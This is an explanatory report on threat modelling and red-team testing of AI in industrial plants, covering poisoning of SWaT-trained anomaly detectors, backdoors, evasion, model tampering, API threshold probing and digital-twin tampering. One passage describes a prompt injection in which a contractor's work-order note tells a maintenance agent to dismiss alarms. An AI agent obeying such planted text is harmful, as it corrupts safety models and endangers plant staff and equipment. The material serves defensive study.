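# Threat modelling and adversarial testing of industrial AI against data poisoning and model manipulation

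## AI components in industrial systems and how they can be attacked

Factories, utilities and logistics firms use machine-learning models to spot faults, predict when equipment will need maintenance, inspect products and plan supply. These models learn from data, usually the plant's own sensor records. Anyone who can alter that data, the trained model or the live readings can therefore alter what the model reports. To prepare for such attacks, organisations use threat modelling, in which they work out on paper what could be attacked, who might do it, how and with what effect, and what to do about it. They also use adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which authorised testers use an attacker's methods to try to make the system fail.

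Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment and processes. An industrial control system (ICS) is OT that runs an industrial process. It includes controllers, sensors, networks and operator stations.

### From a sensor reading to a decision

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design is a small working treatment plant that produces five gallons of filtered water a minute. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment Systems* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes how the plant controls the water level in its raw-water tank. A sensor tagged LIT-101 measures the level and sends the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that runs the first of the plant's six stages. The PLC opens or closes the inlet valve and starts or stops the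 pump to stage two. This is a control loop, in which a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target (the set point), and an actuator such as a valve or pump acts. The cycle repeats at intervals ranging from a few milliseconds to minutes (US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), guide to operational technology (OT) security, 2023).

The same reading also goes to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) workstation, which receives data from every PLC and shows operators the state of the plant. A historian, the database that stores a plant's sensor readings and events over time, records the reading once a second, along with the values from the other 50 sensors and actuators.

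AI often enters an industrial system at the historian, when an engineer exports a long run of records and cleans them to make a training set. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) built eleven anomaly detectors from SWaT data. They removed the timestamps and invalid rows, dropped seven variables that never changed, and rescaled the remaining 44 to run from 0 to 1.

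An anomaly detector learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. It often trains on normal records alone, because a plant has plenty of those and few examples of attacks. In service, it scores each new reading, or each short run of readings, by how unusual it is. Engineers set the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm on the operator's screen. Some models also close the control loop by sending a new set point or command back to the controller.

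A digital twin is a software model of a physical asset or process that stays up to date by taking in data from the real one. It can use the same data stream as the PLC, so a false reading from LIT-101 would cause errors in both.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers describe a component's position in an industrial system by its level in the Purdue model, which runs from the machinery at level 0 to the business networks at levels 4 and 5. The AI uses below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies.

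| Level | What sits there | An AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps | Supplying the data that train predictive models |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | A small pre-trained model on the controller that detects anomalies locally |
| 2, local supervision | SCADA systems, operator screens | Picking up early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
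| 3, site-wide supervision | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Predicting maintenance needs from historian data |
| 4 and 5, enterprise and business networks | Office IT, business planning | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows; analysis of OT and IT data together to detect threats |

LIT-101 is a level 0 device, its PLC is at level 1, the SCADA workstation at level 2 and the historian at level 3. (Goh and colleagues also speak of a "Level 0" and a "Level 1" in SWaT, but they mean the plant's two networks.)

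CISA observes that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The reasons are mostly practical. At the lower levels, the data are streams of numbers, the answer must arrive within a control cycle, and the hardware may have little memory. A small model that outputs a class or a score can work within these limits. A language model is larger and slower, may give different answers to the same question, and sometimes produces false information. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies are wary of any AI that has direct control, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it.

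### The attacks, and where each one enters

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. The poisoning happens between the historian and the finished training set. Ozbek and colleagues list the weak points there: historian exports, archived sensor traces, engineering workstations, alarm logs, operators' annotations and automated preprocessing.

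One of the SWaT experiments shows how this could happen. Goh and colleagues made the level sensor of the stage-three tank report 1,100 mm for seven minutes. The PLC ran the pump as it would for an oversupply of water, and the real level fell below the low mark. This attack works on a plant with no AI, but it also leaves about 420 one-second records in the historian. If someone files those records under normal operation, deliberately or by mistake, a detector trained on the archive may learn to treat a draining tank with a high level reading as normal.

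A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input pattern, the trigger, is present. An inspection model might grade castings correctly for months and still pass any cracked casting that carries a certain ink mark. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs. In a factory, the attacker would need access to both the image archive and the production line. An attacker who writes the training code or supplies the model does not need the archive. This is why there is concern about the AI supply chain, which consists of the outside data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and services that go into an AI system.

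Evasion attacks alter a model's inputs during operation without changing the model itself. An intruder who slightly lowers the vibration readings from a worn bearing could keep a maintenance model from flagging it. The attacker can alter the data at any point from the field device to the data feed that reaches the model. Physics limits what an attacker can do. A tank cannot gain half a metre of water in a second, and a level that rises with no inflow would appear anomalous to any detector that monitors both variables.

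Model manipulation covers backdoors, evasion and model tampering. Model tampering is an unauthorised change to a trained model's weights (the numbers it learned), thresholds, configuration or file. If someone doubles the alarm threshold on the server, the detector keeps running but may never raise an alarm again. An attacker can tamper with the finished model wherever the plant or its vendor stores, delivers or updates it. NIST's closest term is model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters. NIST classes it as a training-time attack and finds it mostly in supply chains and in federated learning, where several sites train a shared model by sending updates to a central server.

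Drift is a loss of accuracy that happens without an attacker, because the process or its data have changed since training. For example, a plant fits a stronger pump and the detector starts raising alarms about healthy flow rates. Drift begins in the physical process, at level 0, and appears as a decline in the model's performance. Poisoning can produce the same decline. Worse, the usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent data, which is the step that poisoning exploits.

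Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model, and laboratory results depend heavily on this. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. NIST calls this a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send inputs and watch the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and might know the type of model but not its weights.

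### What differs from office IT

A wrong output from an AI component in an industrial system can hurt someone. In office systems, the main concern is the confidentiality and integrity of data. In operational technology (OT), NIST ranks human safety first and protection of the process second, and considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. The risk to safety also restricts defenders, who cannot responsibly test an attack on a running chemical plant.

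Industrial plants must run with very little downtime. Rebooting a component, the standard remedy in an office, may halt production, so owners schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and they and their vendors test software changes thoroughly before installing them. Operators who discover a compromised model inside a controller may have to keep the plant running on manual or conventional control until the next planned outage.

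NIST also puts the life of a typical OT component at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for an IT component, and some whole systems last more than 20. Older equipment often lacks encryption, error logging or even password protection. A model at level 3 may therefore depend on readings from a device that cannot prove they are genuine.

The model, by contrast, may change often. CISA advises owners to keep updating models with new plant data to improve precision and reduce errors. This is sensible, because a detector that was never retrained would slowly become useless as the plant changed. But each round of retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data. A firm could protect its PLC code for a decade and still replace its detector every month with one trained on whatever data the historian recorded.

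### The SWaT dataset

Many experiments on industrial anomaly detectors use data from SWaT, a water treatment plant, and Ozbek and colleagues were still using it in August 2026. Goh and colleagues made the original recording in December 2015. They ran the plant continuously for 11 days, seven of normal operation and four with attacks, and collected 946,722 samples of 51 variables. They attacked by intercepting packets on the plant network and replacing sensor values. The attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour, and 26 of the 36 hit a single sensor or actuator. iTrust, the research centre that runs the plant, lists 41 attacks on its dataset page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, so two studies of the same recording may not count the same attacks.

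All of these attacks target the water process, and a detector is supposed to catch them. To study an attack on the detector itself, researchers have to add one, for instance by inserting some of the attack records into the normal training data. They also can't use the recording to judge how hard it is to break into a plant, because Goh and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already succeeded.

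Even the data from the "normal" week needed correcting. The team started with empty tanks, and the plant took about five hours to settle, with the later tanks taking an hour longer. In 2018 iTrust issued a second version without the first 30 minutes, when staff had been draining the raw-water tank and its level changed although the flow data showed no water going in or out. A detector trained on the first version would also have learned from those 30 minutes. iTrust has since added other recordings, including a 2019 set with malware on an engineering workstation and a 100-hour attack-free run from December 2023.

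### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 one-minute stretches of plant data, 20 of which contain an attack. It raises 30 alarms, of which 15 are correct and 15 are false, so it misses five attacks.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of alarms that are right | 15 of 30, or 0.50 |
| Recall | Share of attacks caught | 15 of 20, or 0.75 |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.60 |
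| False-negative rate | Share of attacks missed (1 − recall) | 5 of 20, or 0.25 |
| False-alarm rate | Share of normal stretches that set off an alarm | 15 of 980, or about 0.015 |

Lowering the alarm threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Researchers like the F1 score because it balances the two, but recall and precision may not be equally important in a plant. A missed attack can damage equipment, while frequent false alarms tire operators and, as CISA warns, can lead them to make further mistakes.

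Precision also depends on how common attacks are, and CISA tells owners to weigh false positives against that base rate. In the SWaT data that Ozbek and colleagues prepared, 12.14% of the samples are attacks. With that share of attacks and the same recall and false-alarm rate, the precision of the detector in the example would rise from 0.50 to 0.87. In a plant where two stretches in 1,000 contain an attack, it would drop to about 0.09, or ten false alarms for every real one. Attacks are presumably even rarer in real plants, so a good F1 score on SWaT is a poor predictor of how many false alarms an operator would face.

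High recall alone is even weaker evidence that a detector works. Ozbek and colleagues tried a twelfth detector, which caught 92% of the attack samples, but only by flagging about 99 of every 100 samples. Its precision was 0.11, compared with 0.12 for flagging samples at random, and they dropped it from the comparison.

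## Threat modelling of models, data pipelines and APIs

In their guidance on AI in OT, CISA and its partner agencies describe a fictional plant that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The one risk they name is that wrong predictions could lead staff to replace equipment too early. They leave out the opposite error, in which the model misses a worn bearing and the generator breaks down. An attacker would probably aim for this second error, so it is a good starting point for a threat model.

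Suppose the plant trains its predictor on historian data, retrains it every month and makes it available through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. Once a day, the plant's maintenance system sends the latest readings to the API and gets back the probability that the generator will fail within 30 days. If the probability is above a threshold, the system opens a work order.

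To model the threats to this system, a team lists its parts, diagrams how data moves between them and marks where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. The team then describes the likely attackers, lists and ranks the attacks they could carry out, and chooses controls and tests. It repeats this work when the system changes.

### Mapping the system

CISA tells owners to inventory their AI components and anything that relies on them. For the generator, this would include the sensors, the PLC, the historian, the monthly data export, the training server, the model file, the API and the maintenance system. It should also include the technicians' repair records, which are easy to forget, because the model needs them to learn which past readings came before a failure. If a vendor supplies any of these, the agencies advise owners to ask for a software bill of materials (a list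 of the software components in a product) and to find out where the vendor hosts its models.

Next, the team draws a data-flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists four types of element in a basic diagram: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. In the example, the vendor is an external entity, the training job is a process and the historian is a data store. The diagram should also show how repair records travel from the maintenance system back to the training server. If a technician replaces a bearing after a warning, the failure never happens, so someone has to decide how to label the readings that led to the warning, and that person's decision influences next month's model.

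A trust boundary is a line on the diagram where data or commands pass between parts that different people control or that deserve different levels of trust. Trust boundaries lie between the OT network and the training server, between the API and the business network, and around the vendor's connection. Another separates the records that any technician can enter from those that an engineer has approved for training. A network map would not show this boundary, because both sets of records may sit on the same server.

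CISA prefers designs in which the OT network pushes data to the AI system and the AI system has no standing connection back in. An intruder on the training server then has no ready-made path to the PLC, but false readings from the plant can still reach the AI system.

The attacker profile records each attacker's goal, knowledge and access. A technician with a grudge can enter false repair records and knows the generator well, but may know nothing about the model. An intruder at the vendor may have the model file but know little about how the plant runs. A criminal on the business network may have only the maintenance system's password for the API. Recording access as a specific permission, such as "can edit closed work orders", is more helpful than writing "insider", because staff can remove or monitor a permission.

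### Listing the threats

Most teams start with STRIDE, a Microsoft method named after six categories of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For each element of the diagram, analysts consider the categories that can apply to its type.

In the generator system, spoofing could mean that another program poses as the maintenance system. Tampering could be an edit to the vibration history. Repudiation would be a problem if nobody kept a log, because an engineer could swap the model and later deny it. Information disclosure would include a leak of the generator's operating pattern, and denial of service would include a flood of requests to the API. Elevation of privilege would occur if a caller permitted only to request predictions found a way to upload a model.

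STRIDE's main strength is that it makes a team go through the whole diagram. However, its categories come from ordinary software, and poisoning fits them awkwardly. A team would file it under tampering and might then choose the usual remedy, a checksum to detect changes to a file. A checksum would not detect a false repair record entered by an authorised technician. STRIDE also does not rank threats. Mauri and Damiani extended it to machine-learning pipelines as STRIDE-AI, which also lacks severity scores, as *CORTEX* (2025) points out.

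NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2, 2025 edition) is more useful for modelling poisoning threats. It covers predictive and generative models separately and classifies attacks by learning stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models, the main classes are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

The capabilities in the taxonomy are useful for the attacker profile. They include control of the training data, the model, or the inputs during use, and the ability to send queries. For each capability, a team can list who at the plant or its vendors has it. But the taxonomy is a vocabulary and a review of research. It has no scores and doesn't cover what a wrong prediction would do to a generator.

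ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, published by the US non-profit MITRE. The May 2026 version (MITRE, 2026) has 101 techniques under 16 tactics, which are an attacker's intermediate aims, such as gaining initial access. Several techniques apply directly to the generator, including "Poison Training Data", "Manipulate AI Model", "AI Supply Chain Compromise" and "Exfiltration via AI Inference API". The catalogue had 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and now has a new release every month.

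Some ATLAS entries come from research rather than criminal attacks. MITRE gives each technique a maturity level, and "feasible" means only that it has worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users sort techniques by this level. It also reports expanded coverage of AI agents and language models, which is less useful to the owner of a small vibration model.

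*CORTEX* reports criticism from Hamon and colleagues, who argue that ATLAS is strong as a taxonomy but does not help users prioritise risks or weigh their impact. CISA suggests using ATLAS with ATT&CK Enterprise, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on office IT. A generator team would also want ATT&CK for ICS to cover the physical side. MITRE added new execution and command-and-control techniques to ATT&CK for ICS in October 2026 (*Updates*, 2026).

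IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems. The owner divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the permitted connections between zones. The standards define four security levels, and higher levels protect a zone against more capable attackers. In the example, the PLC and historian could form one zone, the training server and API another, and the maintenance system a third. The conduit from the historian would only carry data out, and the conduit to the API would accept only prediction requests from the maintenance system.

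The result is a set of rules that firewalls can enforce, which is more concrete than anything STRIDE or ATLAS produces. But a firewall on a conduit checks the sender, recipient and type of each message, and can't verify whether a vibration reading is true.

A team can combine these frameworks. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) uses STRIDE to list the threats to internet-connected indoor farms and ATT&CK for ICS to link those threats to known attacker behaviour. It then uses IEC 62443 zones to choose countermeasures and the DREAD scoring scheme to set priorities.

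### API permissions and what queries reveal

An API for the generator predictor could offer four permissions: to request predictions, send training data, replace the model and write a set point to a controller. The maintenance system needs only the first. A developer may give one account all four to make testing easier, and then never revoke them. Sean Tufts of Claroty says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that many AI-related breaches come from misconfigured permissions or unmanaged APIs. The article also cites an IBM study in which 97% of the organisations that had suffered breaches of their AI lacked proper access controls for it. Claroty sells OT security, and those breaches were of business systems, but the mistake would be just as easy to make in a plant.

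Permission to send training data can be hard to recognise. If a technician closes a work order with "no fault found" and that label goes into next month's training set, everyone who can close a work order can send training data.

Permission to replace the model is more dangerous than permission to change the training data, because a new model takes effect at once, whereas poisoned data has no effect until the next retraining. The API server should reject any model file that lacks a valid digital signature. The signature proves who released the file, but the model may still have been trained on poisoned data.

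Even an attacker who can only request predictions can learn something about a model. One ATLAS technique, as reproduced by MISP, a project for sharing threat information, describes an attacker who queries a model repeatedly and uses the answers as labels to train a copy. The attacker can then use the copy to prepare an evasion attack where the plant's operators can't see it.

Copying a whole model may take many queries, but some details, such as a decision threshold, can be found with very few. Suppose a tester varies only the vibration reading, between 0 and 20 mm/s, to find the threshold that triggers a work order. As long as more vibration always means a higher predicted risk, each answer can halve the range in which the threshold might lie. After 11 queries, the tester knows it to within about 0.01 mm/s (20 ÷ 2¹¹). Neither a limit of 100 queries an hour nor returning only "yes" or "no"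 instead of a probability would prevent this, although the latter would make the whole model harder to copy. The maintenance system sends one request a day, so 11 requests in a row that differ only in the vibration reading should stand out to anyone who reviews the logs.

Queries can also expose the training data. CISA warns that a model may retain process measurements from its training for longer than the plant would otherwise keep them, and that these measurements can reveal what an organisation is doing. An attacker who has poisoned the training data can query the API after the monthly retraining to check whether the poisoning worked.

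AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, make API security harder. A conventional maintenance system sends the same request every day, so its permissions can be narrow and unusual requests are easy to spot. An agent's requests vary with the task and the text it has just read. Suppose a contractor's note in a work order contains an instruction to dismiss the generator's alarms. An agent that can close work orders might follow this prompt injection. The API would receive a valid request from a valid account, and false labels would enter the next training set.

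In May 2026, CISA and agencies in five countries published a guide to using AI agents. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA And ASDs ACSC Publish Joint Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the guide recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Each agent should have its own identity and as few privileges as possible, and people should oversee any high-impact or irreversible action. For the generator, this could mean letting an agent request predictions and draft work orders, but allowing only a technician to close the orders. Mike Carr of Xona Systems, another security firm, told Food Engineering that plants should isolate AI tools from direct access to production equipment and have a person approve any change the tools recommend for critical infrastructure.

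### Ranking threats by physical consequence

Ranking threats takes several kinds of knowledge. *SecMLOps* (2026) applies STRIDE to a machine-learning system. A security engineer rates how likely each threat is, an architect rates its effect on the system, and an operations engineer estimates the operational consequences. In a plant, someone who knows the machine should estimate the operational consequences, because a data scientist is unlikely to know what a failing bearing does to a generator.

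The ratings below are illustrative. They put physical consequence first and use ease of access only to break ties, because multiplying the two scores, as many risk matrices do, can place a frequent nuisance above a rare disaster. "Minor" means cost or delay, "serious" means an unplanned outage or damage to the machine, and "severe" means danger to people or major destruction. Access is easy if the attacker needs only a password or a connection on the business network, moderate if they need a technician's account, and hard if they need administrator rights, the vendor's update channel or a foothold in the OT network.

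| Threat | Access needed | Consequence if the API only gives advice | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training records, such as false "no fault found" entries | Technician's account, or write access to the exported data (moderate) | The next model misses bearing wear, and the generator breaks down (serious) | A second person reviews changed labels; engineers keep a fixed set of past failures out of training | Add marked false records to a copy of the pipeline; check whether the review stops them and whether recall on the fixed set falls |
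| Replaced model or raised threshold | Administrator rights, or the vendor's update channel (hard) | Warnings stop at once (serious) | The server accepts only signed files; two people approve each release | Try to load an unsigned model and a changed threshold on a test server |
| False live readings | Foothold in the OT network (hard) | A worn bearing looks healthy (serious) | Compare vibration with bearing temperature and manual checks | Feed lowered vibration readings to a test copy and see whether the comparison reveals them |
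| Predictions altered on the way to the maintenance system | Control of a server or network device in between (hard) | Planners never see the warning (serious) | Encrypted connection on which both ends prove their identity | Change a test message in transit and confirm that the receiver rejects it |
| Flood of requests | Any machine that can reach the API (easy) | No new predictions; planners return to fixed inspection dates (minor) | Request limits for each caller; a written fallback | Overload the test server and see whether planners switch to the fallback |
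| Stolen API password | Maintenance system's password (easy) | The thief can read predictions and study the model (no direct physical effect) | Password valid from one machine only; review of query logs | Run an authorised series of probing queries and see whether anyone notices |

None of these consequences is worse than serious, because the model can do no more than fail to warn. The generator is then roughly where it would be without AI, with scheduled inspections and an automatic shutdown if vibration becomes dangerous. (It may be slightly worse off if staff have come to rely on the predictions and inspect less.)

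Now suppose the plant lets the API write the generator's load set point, so that the predictor can lower the load on a worn machine and raise it on a healthy one.

| Threat | Rank if the API only gives advice | Rank if the API may write set points |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training records | 1 (serious) | 2 (severe) |
| Replaced model or raised threshold | 2= (serious) | 3= (severe) |
| False live readings | 2= (serious) | 3= (severe) |
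| Messages altered in transit | 2= (serious) | 3= (severe) |
| Flood of requests | 5 (minor) | 6 (serious) |
| Stolen API password | 6 (no direct effect) | 1 (severe) |

The stolen password now ranks first instead of last. It is no easier to steal, but a thief can now use it to run a worn generator at full load until the automatic shutdown is the only protection left. The other threats become more serious for the same reason. There is also less time to react, because a PLC acts on a new set point within one control cycle, whereas a planner might have days to question an odd prediction.

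The controls have to change as well. CISA advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to define when the plant should return to conventional control. The PLC can also enforce its own limits, such as accepting only loads between 40% and 100% of rated output and changes of at most two percentage points a minute. With those limits, someone with the stolen password could still cut the generator from full output to 40%, but it would take half an hour and operators would see it happening. If the PLC also blocked load increases while bearing vibration was high, the team could reasonably lower the rating for the stolen password from severe to serious.

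For safety, CISA recommends testing an AI system first on dedicated test equipment and then in more realistic setups that include real hardware but are not in production. A digital twin can sometimes replace the physical machine.

### Revising the threat model

The generator's model is retrained 12 times a year, so the threat model from the original installation is soon out of date. A full workshop every month would be too much, but after each retraining an engineer can check whether the data sources, the people able to edit labels, the alarm threshold or the API's callers have changed, and can repeat the test on the fixed set of past failures. If recall has dropped, the plant should find out why before it releases the new model.

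Changes that call for revisiting the diagram include a new vendor, a vendor update that adds remote access, a new agent and any permission to write to a controller. CISA advises owners to negotiate contracts that require vendors to explain their AI features, and says vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Without such terms, a plant may not find out that a vendor has replaced a model inside a controller.

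Staff are more likely to keep up threat modelling if it fits into their existing work. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked seven developers at one company what would make them adopt it. The developers wanted templates or checklists, short training sessions and a link to their ticketing system. A plant could attach its monthly checklist to the change request for a new model.

### Whether existing zoning is enough

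Some engineers doubt that AI needs its own threat catalogue. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, told Food Engineering that a plant that follows IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI". He argues that zones and conduits block every connection the owner has not explicitly allowed. An AI feature inside a controller therefore cannot communicate outside its zone unless someone permits it. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation says in the same article that AI "doesn't fundamentally change how cybersecurity should be managed".

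Cunningham and Dotter, who work on ATLAS, agree that traditional security models are essential but say these models do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) goes further, saying that ordinary software security practice is likely to overlook or mishandle threats specific to machine learning.

Reynolds is right about attacks that need a forbidden connection. Good zoning would keep most outsiders away from the generator's API, so a stolen password would be much less useful to them. It would also make the API harder to flood and its messages harder to alter. But some attacks don't need a forbidden connection. A false repair record reaches the training server through a conduit that the plant opened on purpose, a corrupted model from the vendor arrives as an approved update, and a false reading may come from a sensor inside the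 zone.

These attacks can also be gradual. In *Cybersecurity Testing for Industry 4.0*, Ndiaye, Kirdan and Waedt (2024) consider AI security alongside IEC 62443. In their main demonstration, an attack slowly poisons the data of a fault detector on a water treatment simulator. They report that it affected the detector's robustness and performance. An attacker who could supply such data through a permitted conduit would not have to break the zoning.

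Methods designed for AI also have gaps. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three of them to a company's system that uses language models to read customers' emails and write market reports, then compared the results with a standard list of ten risks for language-model applications. All three methods identified data and model poisoning, but none identified supply-chain vulnerabilities or excessive agency (giving an AI system more power to act than it needs). Both risks matter a great deal to a plant that buys its models and is considering letting them write set points. The system in the study was not industrial, and the researchers note that mapping threats to the ten risks involved some interpretation.

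Neither Reynolds nor Cunningham and Dotter cite a trial of AI attacks on a properly zoned plant, so the size of the remaining risk is a matter of judgement. The two approaches are compatible. CISA tells owners to bring AI into their existing security frameworks and to use ATLAS, and MITRE has begun adding AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK Enterprise. It makes sense to zone the plant first, because this reduces the number of people who can reach the model. The plant can then use an AI catalogue to examine what the conduits still let through, including repair records and the vendor's updates.

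### Evidence that threat modelling finds flaws

The most encouraging field study, *The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018), concerns ordinary IT. It introduced threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. The training took less than two hours, and participants came up with 147 different ways to reduce risk. Stevens reports in the study's slides that staff found and fixed three vulnerabilities in public-facing web servers and blocked attempts to hijack five privileged accounts, among other results. He also cautions that the study did not compare threat-modelling frameworks, that participants may have tried to please the researchers, and that the city may not be typical of other organisations.

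Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used a more direct measure in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They gave two threat-modelling tools diagrams and descriptions of two applications deliberately built with a total of 70 known flaws. An expert counted how many of the flaws each tool's output covered. Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool covered 39. The researchers' own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses a language model and draws on AI-specific catalogues including ATLAS, covered 65 at its best.

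Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the banking application's AI customer support, while the best ThreMoLIA runs found them all. This supports the case for AI catalogues, but those ten flaws account for less than half of ThreMoLIA's 23-flaw lead on that application. The other 13 were conventional flaws, where an AI catalogue should matter little. The comparison also favoured ThreMoLIA because its best result merged the output of runs that had extra documentation. With only a data-flow diagram, it covered 46 of the application's 63 flaws, against 35 for Microsoft's tool. The researchers did not count false positives, so a tool that produced a very long list would have had an advantage.

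A shorter list of threats can be more useful than a longer one. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an automotive case study, compared a team using plain STRIDE with a team using a variant that steers analysts towards the greatest risks. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats, but 15 lacked enough information to assess. The other 12 were correct, and four of those were high priority. The second team documented 13 threats, all correct, and eight were high priority. Only one team used each method, so the difference could be due to the people. Still, the result fits the idea of considering physical consequences early.

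STRIDE's thoroughness also depends on who uses it. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, evaluated it with 57 master's students. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the study found that the method took a relatively long time and that the students tended to overlook threats. Tools may help. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) reports a small experiment in which people without security expertise effectively identified threats to an AI system using a guided tool, ThreatFinderAI.

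These studies involved software, vehicles, students and office networks, and none measured the threat modelling of a sensor-based model in a plant. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) observe in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* that research on everyday practice is generally thin. A plant could gather some evidence of its own using the method of Adamov and colleagues. One engineer would insert known flaws into a copy of the generator pipeline, such as an unsigned model or an account with too many permissions, and a team that had not been told about the flaws would try to find them.

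## Digital twins as targets and as test benches

Testers can plant flaws in a copy of a data pipeline to see whether a team finds them, but this does not show how the flaws would affect the machine. A digital twin lets testers study those effects without risking the machine. However, an attacker can also corrupt the twin, and tests on a corrupted twin give misleading results.

*Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology*, a NIST report by Voas, Mell and colleagues (2025), describes four uses of a twin: viewing a static model, running simulations, monitoring a real object and controlling it. The possible damage increases in roughly that order, from a stolen static model that may reveal a design to a hijacked twin that can wreck the machine it controls. Voas and colleagues published their first draft in April 2021 and based their analysis on reasoning rather than experiments.

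### The twin's interfaces

The temperature of a chemical reactor depends on how much heat the reaction gives off and how much the cooling water removes. In this example, the reactor's digital twin takes in sensor readings, answers queries from the vendor, generates training data for an anomaly detector and proposes settings for the cooling water. All figures for this reactor are illustrative.

An attacker who can falsify the sensor data controls what the twin shows. Voas and colleagues note that twins tend to rely on many cheap networked sensors, which may produce untrustworthy data and be hard to upgrade. They recommend standard encryption between the sensors and the twin, as well as hashes, short codes calculated from the data, which reveal whether anyone has altered a message on the way.

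In the preprint *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025) propose a stricter arrangement. A gateway in the plant signs each batch of readings, records a hash of it on a shared ledger and sends the batch through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. If the ledger is unreachable, their procedure logs a warning and sends the data anyway, so an attacker who blocked the ledger could interrupt the audit trail while the data kept flowing. They also acknowledge that a compromised sensor can sign false readings.

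The twin must also stay synchronized with the reactor. Someone who replays old readings could make it show an earlier, healthy state. Accurate timestamps should expose a crude replay. For subtler differences, Voas and colleagues say engineers need a way to check functional equivalence, meaning that the twin and the object produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

Gradual wear makes this check difficult because a metal part may develop hairline fractures that its twin lacks. Engineers therefore have to recalibrate the twin from time to time, which gives an attacker the same opportunity as retraining a model. Suppose they recalibrate every week and investigate any gap of more than 2 °C between the twin and the readings. False readings that drift by 0.1 °C a day never differ from the twin by more than 0.7 °C, but after ten weeks the twin is wrong by 7 °C.

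An attacker might instead change the twin's parameters. One of these describes how easily heat passes from the reactor into the cooling water. In a simple model,

heat removed = k × (reactor temperature − cooling-water temperature).

If k is 10 kW per degree and the temperature difference is 100 °C, the twin calculates that the water removes 1,000 kW of heat. If someone raises the stored k to 11.5, the twin calculates 1,150 kW, so it recommends less cooling than the reactor needs.

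Voas and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of a twin's definition, so that users can compare it with a hash of their own copy and detect tampering or counterfeits. Because someone could hack the web page with the published hash, they propose a blockchain or separate offline copies as alternatives. But a definition describes a type of object, such as this model of reactor, while the parameters for one reactor change at every recalibration, so the plant would need to approve a new hash each time. If engineers had fitted k to false data, the hash of those parameters would still match the approved one.

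Vendors, customers and other twins may all query the reactor's twin. The twin is convenient for them because it holds all the reactor's data in one place, but Voas and colleagues warn that this also lets an attacker who compromises it get everything. Strong authentication and access rules keep strangers out, but they do not stop an authorised user, or someone with that user's password, from running simulations to look for settings that would damage the reactor. The plant would receive no unusual commands during these simulations.

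Digital twins that query each other can pass on errors. Voas and colleagues suggest setting conditions that one twin's output must meet before another accepts it. If a cooling tower's twin accepts only water temperatures between 10 and 60 °C, it will reject a false value of 90 °C but still accept a false 35 °C when the true temperature is 45 °C.

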